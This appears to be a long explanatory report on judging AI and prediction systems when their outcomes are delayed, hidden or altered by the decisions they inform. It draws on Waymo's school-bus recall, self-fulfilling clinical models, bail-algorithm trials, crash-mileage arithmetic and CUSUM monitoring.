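These verdicts are expert opinions, and the experts had not examined the patients. A clinical officer may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already tried the drug. "Safe and appropriate" is a modest standard, since advice can meet it without being worth a busy clinician's time. The trial found no clear difference in treatment failures between the groups, so it can't show that ignoring the alerts harmed anyone. Still, the AI would have been wrong in most of these overrides only if clinicians had good reasons unknown to the experts in a very large number of cases.

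A low override rate can be just as misleading. Clinicians who trust a tool too much will accept its mistakes, like the radiologists who became less accurate when a mammography AI gave them wrong suggestions. A falling rate might mean that the AI has improved, that staff have stopped checking it, or that they have learned which alerts they can click through.

Overrides are more useful for choosing which cases to follow up than for scoring the AI. When a clinician completely rejects a serious alert, the clinician or the AI is probably wrong, so a hospital that can follow up only a few hundred patients would learn more from these cases than from a random sample of the same size. It would still need a random sample to estimate how often the AI is wrong overall, because the overrides leave out every AI mistake that the clinician accepted.

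### The school-bus recall

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains the company's own account.

Waymo had long designed its software to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. Most of the fleet had the new release by mid-September.

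The first known incident was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. A news report about a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same date led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. The Atlanta car had driven around the front of the bus and past its stop arm, near children who were getting off. NHTSA had one report and no crashes, but it reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

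In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that their cars were passing stopped buses more often, and traced the cause. The company finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known incident. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, and of no collisions.

The crash rate could not have revealed this fault, which caused no injury crashes. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in those eight weeks and had roughly 11 injury crashes from all causes, and chance could have changed that number by six or seven. Most of California's new measures would not have detected the fault either, because the cars did not break down, get stuck or need to brake hard, though police notices of traffic violations might have.

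No study linking school bus violations to injuries was needed to treat the Waymo violations as a defect, because it was clear how they could cause harm. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes an incident in Austin in which the car moved off while a student was crossing the street. But the incidents could not be used to estimate how many children the fault would eventually have injured.

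The incidents continued after the correction. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by January 2026, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, described one of them in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

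On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils in Austin. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. A tally of interventions that treated the assistant's answer as the truth would have recorded the car's stop as a mistake.

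Six vehicles passed that bus, and people were driving five of them. This makes it hard to judge the company's claim, in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), that its corrected software was better than human drivers in these situations. The claim could be true even if the violations continued. Testing it would require knowing how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus, which a count of violations doesn't include.

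In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The correction therefore did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced the weekly rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before that date. If NHTSA's incidents extend well into 2026, the later period contains several times as many school weeks, so it could contain most of the incidents even if the weekly rate fell substantially. People were also looking harder for violations by then. The bus in the January incident had cameras that photograph vehicles passing its stop arms, and a district without such cameras would have fewer violations to report even if the cars behaved identically.

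NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't work out the rate before and after. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. That may reflect better software, but a citation requires someone to see the violation and write the ticket. A rate per stopped bus would be much better evidence. Waymo's logs should show how often its cars encountered a stopped bus, and the bus cameras could help provide the same figure for human drivers.

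## When acting on a prediction changes the outcome it is judged by

When a test driver takes the wheel from a self-driving car, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed. The same difficulty arises whenever people act on a prediction, because the decision can hide the outcome or change it. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have defaulted, and a court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have missed a court date. The decision changes the outcome when doctors treat a patient whom a model flagged and the patient recovers.

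Waiting longer does not help in either case, because the missing result will never arrive. Better measurement does not help because every recorded outcome may already be correct, unlike with incorporation bias, where the recorded outcome is partly based on the model's own output. A changed outcome looks like any other, whereas a hidden one leaves a blank in the data. An analyst who doesn't know about the treatment will therefore count the changed outcome as the model's mistake.

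### Outcomes that a decision hides

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named the first difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to use machine learning to approve them. Human loan officers had made all the past decisions. If the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the company could check who was right from the repayment record. But there was no repayment record for loans the officers had refused, including those the AI would have approved. The company could therefore use the data to test whether stricter lending would lose less money, but not whether it could safely lend to more people.

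Selective labels also distort what a model learns. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained on observed outcomes estimates how often defendants released by a judge miss court, while its users think the estimate applies to all defendants. Suppose judges release young people with long criminal records only when a relative comes to the hearing to vouch for them, and the court file doesn't mention relatives. Nearly all of those released return to court. A model trained on the files will learn that young people with long records rarely miss court, and will recommend releasing those without a relative to vouch for them too.

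### Outcomes that treatment changes

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as at high risk of death. Without treatment, 40% of the flagged patients and 5% of the other 900 would die, exactly as the model predicts. Doctors treat the flagged patients, which halves their risk.

| | Flagged patients untreated | Flagged patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
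| Deaths among the 900 others | 45 | 45 |
| Share of all deaths that the model flagged | 47% | 31% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The treatment saves 20 lives but makes the model score worse on every measure. Its 40% prediction now looks twice as high as it should be, and it appears to miss more than two-thirds of the deaths. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, falls because the treated patients' outcomes are now closer to those of the other patients. A hospital that looked only at these figures might switch the model off and stop preventing those deaths.

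*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If the predictions look too high and clinicians follow the recommendations closely, their actions may be preventing the predicted events, but if they mostly ignore the recommendations, the model is probably wrong.

Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for a model whose predictions look too high, but here it would do harm. The retrained model would give the flagged patients a 20% risk, which is their risk when doctors treat them. A doctor deciding whether to treat them needs to know their risk without treatment. If the hospital treats only patients whose estimated risk is above 30%, these patients would no longer qualify, and deaths among them would go back up to 40. The next retraining would raise the estimate to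 40% again, so whether patients were treated would depend on which update the hospital was using.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

The table can also be read from right to left. Suppose the hospital has been treating all 1,000 patients, and 20 of the 100 whom the model rates as high-risk die. The treatment then becomes scarce, the hospital withholds it from that group, and 40 of them die. The 20 extra deaths raise the AUC from 0.61 to 0.70 and the share of deaths that the model flagged from 31% to 47%, so the model looks better.

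van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a more realistic example. A cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model relies on how fast the tumour is growing, because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre ends up treating the patients who benefit least, the others die even sooner than before, and the model's predictions look excellent. The example is hypothetical, but doctors do use such scores this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to keep doctors from overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

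The paper's main result covers a deliberately simple case. The model divides patients into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated everyone or no one, and afterwards they treat only one of the groups. The mix of patients stays the same and only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC must come from that group's outcomes. Whether the change is a good sign depends on which group gained or lost the treatment.

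| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The AUC fell at the hospital that saved 20 lives (bottom row) and rose at the hospital that lost 20 (top row). This result doesn't depend on the model's AUC on past data, so a model that did very well in testing can still do harm. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1, without assuming unusually strong treatment effects.

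The paper also proves that if a model's probabilities are accurate both before and after doctors start using it, then either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed. In the worked example, the 40% estimate could stay correct only if the treatment didn't work. The paper concludes that a model whose calibration stays stable in this way is useless for treatment decisions, which is right when a model is introduced but not at every later check. A retrained model can be well calibrated because it keeps a good policy in place, and withdrawing it would still cause deaths.

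Hospitals seldom treated everyone or no one before they had a model, and an AUC can also change because the patients have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend their table only for reviewing a model that a hospital has already introduced without a proper trial. They suggest that successful treatment might also explain poor results such as those of the Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan. That is possible in principle, but the Michigan figures can't confirm it. The more practical warning is for regulators, because American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, which would not reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prediction.

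Retraining can make such a prediction permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model trained on data from 2015 to 2020 gives a 9% chance of survival to patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. For the next five years these patients don't get ECMO, and they die. The retrained model then puts their chance at 0%. If the machines had improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, the data wouldn't show it.

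A self-fulfilling prediction can also do damage when it is right. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such predictions "operative", because they affect only how the outcome comes about. When doctors withdraw care, a patient whom no treatment could have saved dies, and so does a patient who would have lived with continued care. Their records look the same, so doctors can't learn from them which patients they were wrong to give up on.

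### Random holdouts

The most direct remedy is to pick some flagged cases and not act on the prediction for them. A bank can approve a few of the loans its model would refuse, and a hospital can leave a few flagged patients on their usual care. These cases have to be picked at random. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) shows that a random sample of outcomes gives an unbiased measure of performance, while outcomes that depend on the model's own decisions generally do not. The paper also proposes filling in missing outcomes with the model's own probabilities, corrected against the outcomes that did arrive. But if no cases are set aside in this way, no outcomes ever arrive for the cases the model rejects, so nobody can check the correction there.

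A small holdout gives only a rough estimate of the death rate without treatment. If the hospital in the example leaves 10% of the flagged group untreated, that is 10 patients, of whom about four will die. Four deaths in 10 gives a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 74%, which includes both the model's prediction of 40% and the treated patients' death rate of 20%. Even if the prediction is exactly right, there is about a one in six chance of two or fewer deaths.

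Each death in the holdout also represents ten in the whole flagged group, so one death more or less changes the estimate a lot. The hospital would estimate that the model had caught 31% of all deaths if there were two deaths in the holdout, and 57% if there were six.

The hospital could combine several years of results. To have an 80% chance of telling a 40% risk from a 20% risk, it would need about 50 untreated patients, which at this rate means screening about 5,000. About ten of those 50 would die because they were not treated.

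### Lenient and strict judges

Some judges release more defendants than others, and researchers can use this difference to test an algorithm without releasing dangerous defendants at random, which no court would do. Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction for this. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases, assigned roughly at random. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants and the strict judge releases 700. The researchers start with the lenient judge's 900 and remove the 200 that an algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had jailed them. The lenient judge released the remaining 700, so their outcomes are all on record. If 70 of them missed court, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 700, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

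*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that this study and a later one on bail by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) both found that algorithms could do better than some judges.

The method puts nobody at additional risk, because it uses decisions that judges have already made. It assumes that the judges' cases are comparable. If the lenient judge had easier cases, the algorithm would look better than it is. The method also can't test an algorithm that releases more people than the most lenient judge does, and it depends heavily on that one judge's caseload. In the comparison, the 100 defendants whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, although the algorithm might have released some of them.

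### Adjusting for the treatment

Analysts can also estimate what would have happened without the treatment. If a trial has found that the treatment halves the risk of death, then 20 deaths among the flagged patients imply about 40 without it, which is what the model predicted. This calculation takes little work, but it assumes that the treatment works as well in these patients as in the trial. If it reduces their risk by only a quarter, 20 deaths imply about 27 without treatment, and the model overestimated the risk.

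Without a trial, analysts have to compare treated patients with similar untreated ones. This comparison assumes that the records include everything that affected both the doctors' decision and the outcome, and that every kind of patient had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under assumptions of this kind, but only a range when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the data.

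Both assumptions can easily fail in this example. If doctors treat all 100 flagged patients, there are no untreated patients to compare them with. If they leave out ten who look surprisingly well, those ten were probably less likely to die anyway, so the comparison could make the treatment look useless.

Balcarcel and colleagues describe models that predict risk with and without treatment, so a doctor might see, for example, a 40% risk without it and 20% with it. Such a model would avoid the retraining problem, but it needs either data from randomised trials or the same assumption about complete records, which nobody can fully test.

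Another proposal, in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, is to give less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. That would weaken the feedback, but if doctors act on every warning, every flagged patient's outcome has been influenced. A further approach fills in missing outcomes where experts consistently agree. If nearly every judge would jail a certain type of defendant, the analyst assumes that such defendants would have missed court if released. The filled-in outcomes are then based on expert opinion, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

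### Randomising who sees the prediction

A trial can leave every decision to a human and randomise only whether that person sees the model's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial in bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases a defendant on a signature or demands cash bail. The judge received a recommendation in 948 hearings and none in the other 943. The recommendation was based on a risk score, which a formula calculates from the defendant's age and criminal history.

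The researchers could compare the two groups even though nobody knows what the defendants given cash bail would have done without it. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges without the score release 750, of whom 150 miss court. Judges with the score release 740, of whom 140 miss court. Because defendants are assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released, and the researchers don't have to know that number. The second group has ten fewer of these people among those released, so it must have ten more among those given cash bail. They account for all ten of the extra bail decisions, so the score has prevented ten mistakes without adding any needless bail.

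In the real trial, the judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of hearings after seeing it, compared with 69.9% without seeing it. The decisions did not become significantly more accurate. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if judges told defendants about their scores and that changed how the defendants behaved.

It is harder to say how the score would have done alone, since it never decided a case. These are the hearings in which the judge did not see it:

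| | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released on signature | 510 | 195 |
| Judge set cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge's choice matched the score's in 659 hearings, so those hearings don't favour either. The outcomes of the 195 are known because the judge released them, so only the 89 are uncertain. Even if all 89 would have come to court, which is the best case for the score, it would still have made more mistakes than the judge if fewer than 53 of the 195 missed court.

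Ben-Michael and colleagues refined this calculation to use both groups and allow for chance. They found that the score alone would have been significantly less accurate than the judge on missed court dates and on new violent crime. Relying on it would have meant requiring cash bail from too many people who didn't need it. An LLM in the judge's place also did worse.

This doesn't contradict the earlier bail studies. Contraction compares an algorithm with a judge at the same release rate, but here the rates differed. The Dane County score recommended cash bail in 36% of these hearings, and the judge imposed it in 25%. The main comparison also treats a needless demand for bail and a missed court date as equally bad. A county that worried more about missed dates might prefer the harsher score.

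Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial, like the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, the best way to test a medical model. If the example hospital let doctors use the software for 1,000 patients but not for another 1,000, about 65 patients would die in the first group and 85 in the second. If the software also scored the second group without showing anyone the results, the 40 deaths among the 100 patients it flagged in that group would confirm the 40% prediction.

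Even so, two counts of this size can easily differ by 24 by chance, so the trial would need to be larger to establish that the model saved lives. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years from planning to publication, and by then patients and treatments may have changed so much that the model needs retesting.

### Who can afford to withhold action

Leest and colleagues held focus groups with people who run machine-learning systems, and three of the seven teams said that their interventions hid the outcomes they needed. Two teams, one in financial technology and one in e-commerce, used holdouts. A member of the financial technology team explained that the model makes predictions for part of the traffic, "but we don't act on them". A team in industrial technology asked affected customers whether its interventions had been appropriate, which is better than no feedback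 but measures the customers' opinion instead of the outcome.

The industrial team and a banking team said regulation or business risk prevented them from withholding action. For the industrial team, missing a problem was much worse than raising a false alarm, so the cases it would have learned most from were also the riskiest to leave alone.

In medicine the objection is also ethical. A hospital that knows a treatment halves deaths can't reasonably deny it to patients just to check a model's prediction. The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether acting on the model's advice helps, as with the radiotherapy patients, for whom following the model was more dangerous than ignoring it. A hospital could also restrict the holdout to patients just above the treatment threshold, where doctors are least sure that treatment is worthwhile. It would then learn little about the patients at highest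 risk.

Lenders can run holdouts more easily, because they bear much of the loss themselves if a randomly approved borrower defaults. But they have less reason to. D'Amour points out that lenders lose money on the mistakes they can see, such as defaults, but they can't see when they reject applicants who would have repaid, and those mistakes mostly hurt the applicants.

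## How long outcome feedback takes and why

A lender that approves a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse will eventually learn which of them repay, but perhaps not for a year or more. This wait for the outcome to happen is the outcome horizon, which is only one part of feedback latency. Somebody then has to record the outcome. One outcome rarely provides much evidence about a model, so enough of them have to accumulate before somebody can analyse the results and release them.

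A car crash follows a driving decision almost immediately, so the delay comes from reporting and publishing the data. Federal crash reports on self-driving cars become public after several months, according to Scanlon and colleagues, while the national figures on human drivers often take many months and sometimes more than a year. Studies of insurance claims take even longer, because people need time to file claims. Comparing self-driving cars with human drivers requires data on both, so the comparison has to wait for the slower source. The insurance institute's July 2026 analysis covered crashes only up to December 2024.

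### The timetables of two trials

In MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial, Gommers and colleagues had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues needed only 14 days to see whether a treatment had failed.

| | MASAI | Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling participants | 20 months (April 2021 to December 2022) | 12 weeks (April to July 2025) |
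| Outcome horizon for the last participant | 2 years | 2 weeks |
| Recording, analysis and release | 14 months (to January 2026) | 10 months (to June 2026) |
| Total | 4 years 9 months | 13 months |

The enrolment row shows the time it took to accumulate events, since both trials needed thousands of participants to produce enough of them. This period overlaps with the horizon, because the first Swedish women had completed their two years before the last had completed one year. The last row before the total combines two parts of the latency because the published dates don't separate them.

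The Kenyan trial's horizon was about fifty times shorter, but its total delay was only about four times shorter. Most of that delay came after the last patient's 14 days ended. The researchers submitted their paper four and a half months later, and the journal took another five and a half months to accept it. Preparation also took time. The global health organisation PATH (2025) announced the trial six weeks before the first patient enrolled, and planning must have begun well before that.

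People close to a trial can learn the result much sooner. The two academics who advised on extending the Kenyan trial used initial results for the estimate they gave on 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment closed. The clinics' managers could in principle have acted on those results almost a year before other hospitals could read them. The delay therefore depends partly on who needs the result. Peer review protects outsiders from a mistaken analysis, but a company monitoring its own product does not have to wait for it.

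Extending the trial to detect modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would have required 100,000 or more patients. The clinics enrolled about 800 a week, so enrolment would have taken at least two years and five months, even though the follow-up for each patient would still have been 14 days.

A trial can also release results in stages. MASAI published an interim analysis of its first 80,033 women, described by Sánchez. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, and radiologists recalled 2.2% and 2.0% of women respectively. These figures were available soon after screening because they come from the screening visit and the tests that follow it. They were enough to show that detection had not collapsed, which is the purpose of an early safety check, but they could not show how many cancers the screening had missed.

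The wait is also long enough that makers have often replaced the software by the time a trial reports its results. MASAI used version 1.7 of its AI. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the figures were 44.5% and 45.0%. This suggests that MASAI's finding on interval cancers could still hold for version 2.1, but the evidence is indirect because a screening programme's results also depend on how radiologists respond to the scores.

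The Kenyan trial was much faster but has the same problem. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better. They describe their results as "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability".

### How rarity sets the waiting time

Crashes have almost no horizon, so they show the effect of rarity most clearly. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars has driven *m* miles without a single crash of some type, and human drivers have *r* such crashes per mile. If the fleet were only as safe as people, the chance of such a clean record would be

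e^(−*rm*)

This falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet therefore needs about 3/*r* crash-free miles before anyone can say with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers.

The table applies this to a fleet that drives 3.5 million miles a week. That figure is an assumption, because Waymo says only that it drives "millions of miles per week". Its published totals imply an average of about 2.9 million a week between January 2025 and June 2026. The fleet was growing during that period, so 3.5 million is a reasonable guess for the end of it. The first two human rates are Waymo's benchmarks, and the third is the national death rate for 2024, from Scanlon and colleagues.

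| Outcome | Human rate | Miles needed without an event | Time with no event | Time with one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | 1.6 days | 2.5 days |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | 4 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| Death | 1.20 per 100 million miles | 250 million | 16 months | 26 months |

The last column is there because a clean record depends partly on luck. At Waymo's own injury rate, about two in five stretches of 0.8 million miles would include an injury crash. One crash doesn't rule out a favourable finding for the fleet, but it raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

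These times are less exact than they look because the calculation simplifies several things. It treats the human rate as perfectly known and assumes that the software and driving conditions stay the same. Constant conditions are an unrealistic assumption for a period as short as two days, which might be a quiet weekend. The calculation also covers only the time needed to accumulate miles. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 came out in late September, so recording and releasing the data takes far longer than the driving for injury crashes, although the driving takes longest for deaths.

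The death rate is the least suitable of the three. Waymo counts crashed vehicles, and a two-car collision that kills one person is one death but two crashed vehicles. The matching human rate is therefore probably higher than 1.20, which would lower the mileage needed. But the national rate includes rural highways, while Waymo's figures come from city streets, where the rate could be quite different.

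A claim that a fleet is much safer than human drivers also needs more evidence than a claim that it is merely safer. To show that its death rate is at least 80% below the human rate, the fleet would need to drive five times as many miles without a death. That is 1.25 billion miles, or nearly seven years at this pace.

More data on human drivers would hardly make the comparison with Waymo's cars more precise. Waymo's cars had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human benchmark. Waymo recalculated the uncertainty in this comparison for different amounts of human driving. The difference would have been statistically significant with only 10 million human miles, and beyond 100 million the margin of error barely changed. Nearly all the uncertainty came from Waymo's 34 crashes, so only more driving by its own cars could reduce it.

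### The RAND calculation

The argument goes back to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they were safe. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

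Estimating the death rate to within 20% of its true value, at 95% confidence, would take much longer, because the usual formula requires about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, the same fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take 400 years (GlobalSpec).

When RAND published the report, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million self-driving miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers would also need other methods, such as simulations and tests of particular scenarios. Scanlon and colleagues say the report, like others, counted deaths when it should have counted crashed vehicles, but correcting this would not shorten the 400-year test period enough to make it practical.

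Commercial service has since outgrown the 100-car fleet that RAND assumed. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation. At 3.5 million miles a week, it would cover the 275 million in about 18 months and the 8.8 billion in 48 years. The 275 million would be enough only if there had been no deaths, and only if the death rate for human drivers used as the comparison suited the streets where Waymo drove.

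The conclusion about proof before release also still holds, because most of these miles came after Waymo had opened its service to the public. Its passengers and the people around its cars were exposed to whatever risk the early software had. Waymo defends this by citing another RAND study, which modelled the choice between releasing cars that are slightly safer than people and waiting years for much safer ones. The study found that early release could prevent more harm. That is a good argument if the cars are already at least slightly safer, but the outcome data needed to show this is missing.

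Simulation is one way to learn something about deaths without waiting for them. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with their software. In the simulations, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results make it plausible that the software prevents deaths. But the simulations include only crashes that people had, so they can't reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

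### Noticing that a system has got worse

Overseers of a system already in use have some evidence that it is safe, and want to know quickly if it stops being safe. An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to this. Testing each week's crashes at the 5% level would produce a false alarm about every 20 weeks even if nothing had changed.

The CUSUM test, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by adding up the evidence over time. Suppose overseers want to detect a doubling of Waymo's injury crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. At 3.5 million miles a week, they should expect 2.35 crashes a week at the old rate and 4.69 at the new one. Each week they update a score:

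new score = old score + (number of crashes × ln 2) − 2.35

Each crash adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the score because crashes are twice as likely if the rate has doubled. The overseers subtract the 2.35 every week because a week with few crashes is evidence against a doubling. If the score falls below zero, they reset it to zero. Without the reset, years of good driving would build up a large negative score that could hide a recent rise in crashes.

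They raise the alarm when the score passes a threshold, here ln 1000, or 6.91. At that point the evidence since the last reset favours a doubling by 1,000 to one. With weekly updates, the average time between false alarms is at least 1,000 weeks, or 19 years. In this invented example, the alarm comes in week 7.

| Week | Injury crashes | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.96 | 0 (reset) |
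| 2 | 4 | +0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 6 | +1.81 | 2.24 |
| 4 | 5 | +1.12 | 3.36 |
| 5 | 3 | −0.27 | 3.10 |
| 6 | 7 | +2.51 | 5.60 |
| 7 | 6 | +1.81 | 7.42 |

After the rate doubles, the score rises by an average of 4.69 × 0.69 − 2.35, or about 0.91 a week. Dividing the threshold by 0.91 gives 7.6 weeks. The resets shorten the average wait a little, to about seven weeks.

Serious-injury crashes are about sixty times rarer, at 0.011 per million miles, or two a year for this fleet. The same division gives nearly nine years to detect a doubling, or about eight after accounting for the resets. For both types of crash, the alarm comes after about 32 crashes, when 16 would have been normal, but serious-injury crashes take much longer to reach that number.

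The threshold is stricter than it needs to be for such a rare event. At ln 1000, a false alarm about serious injuries would come less than once in a thousand years. If the overseers lowered the threshold to ln 20, they would detect a doubling sooner, in about three years, and still have a false alarm only once every few decades. But the company will probably replace the software several times in those three years.

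A decline in safety therefore takes longer to detect in a safer system. If Waymo's cars had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, a doubling of that rate would be detectable in little more than a week.

If Waymo's serious-injury crash rate doubled, it would still be far below the human benchmark, so slow detection of a doubling would do limited harm. If its cars became as dangerous as human drivers, the rate would rise nineteenfold, and a CUSUM test designed for a rise of that size would detect it in about five weeks. Crash outcomes can therefore reveal a severe decline in safety fairly quickly, but they are slow to reveal a moderate decline, such as one that affects only a few kinds of situation.

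The same arithmetic applies to a clinic. A programme that screens 10,000 women a year with AI support could expect about 16 interval cancers among them at the rate in the MASAI trial. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly a year of screening, plus up to two more years for the cancers to appear.

All these times assume that the system doesn't change while overseers count outcomes. If it does change, the full record mixes old and new versions, which hides the effects of recent changes. But a single software version may never drive far enough to be judged alone, and it is unclear how large a change makes a new version. Scanlon and colleagues discuss a compromise, a rolling window that covers only the latest miles. A 50-million-mile window would span about 14 weeks and contain about 34 of Waymo's injury crashes, though probably no serious ones. Scanlon and colleagues advise choosing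 the window before looking at the results, because an analyst who tries several can usually find one that supports a preferred conclusion.

### Judging a model before all the outcomes are in

Overseers often have to judge a model before all the outcomes are known. Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans, and its model correctly predicts that 10% will default within a year. If the defaults are spread evenly over the year, 25 borrowers will have defaulted after three months. An analyst who counts the other 975 loans as successes will find a default rate of 2.5% and conclude that the model predicts four times too many defaults. An analyst who leaves out those 975 loans because their outcomes are unknown will make a larger error, because only the 25 defaults remain and the default rate will appear to be 100%.

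A borrower who has not defaulted yet may still do so, but each month without a default makes the loan a little safer than it looked at the start. Of the 975 remaining borrowers, 75 (7.7%) will still default.

Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, works out how much this kind of silence is worth to someone training a model. The setting is one in which labels, the recorded outcomes that a model learns from, count only if they arrive within a fixed waiting period. The usual approach treats the missing labels as lost data, so if 30% arrive in time, 1,000 cases are worth 300. Gaikwad replaces the 30% with an "effective coverage":

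coverage = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*

Here *q* is the share of labels that arrive in time, and *s* is the share of the uncertainty about an outcome that is removed by knowing its label hasn't arrived yet. The formula is exact when every kind of case has the same chance of a timely label. If a missing label reveals nothing about the outcome, *s* is 0 and the coverage is *q*. If every positive case would have been reported by then, a missing label means the case is negative, so *s* is 1 and no information is lost. *s* can also be negative, when one outcome is much more common than the other and the early labels give a misleading picture of the rest.

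Gaikwad proves that the number of cases any learning method needs rises at least in inverse proportion to the coverage, so halving the coverage at least doubles the number of cases needed. The proof that a method can reach this limit covers only some situations, and it assumes that what a lack of feedback implies for each type of case is already known. How to estimate this from incomplete data is still an open question. Gaikwad also shows that when the total time for collecting data is fixed, waiting a moderate time before labelling cases can give better results than labelling them immediately. Experiments on artificial data and on advertising records from the company Criteo supported the main predictions.

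Early labels can distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. Suppose a bank has 100 fraudulent payments. Customers notice 50 of them within a month, and the bank's model had flagged 45 of these. The other 50 are subtler and are discovered over the following year, and the model had flagged only 25 of them. The model's sensitivity appears to be 90% after one month but is 70% once all 100 frauds are known, even though the model has not changed. If the delay were unrelated to how hard a fraud was to detect, the first month's cases would have given roughly the right estimate, though from a smaller sample.

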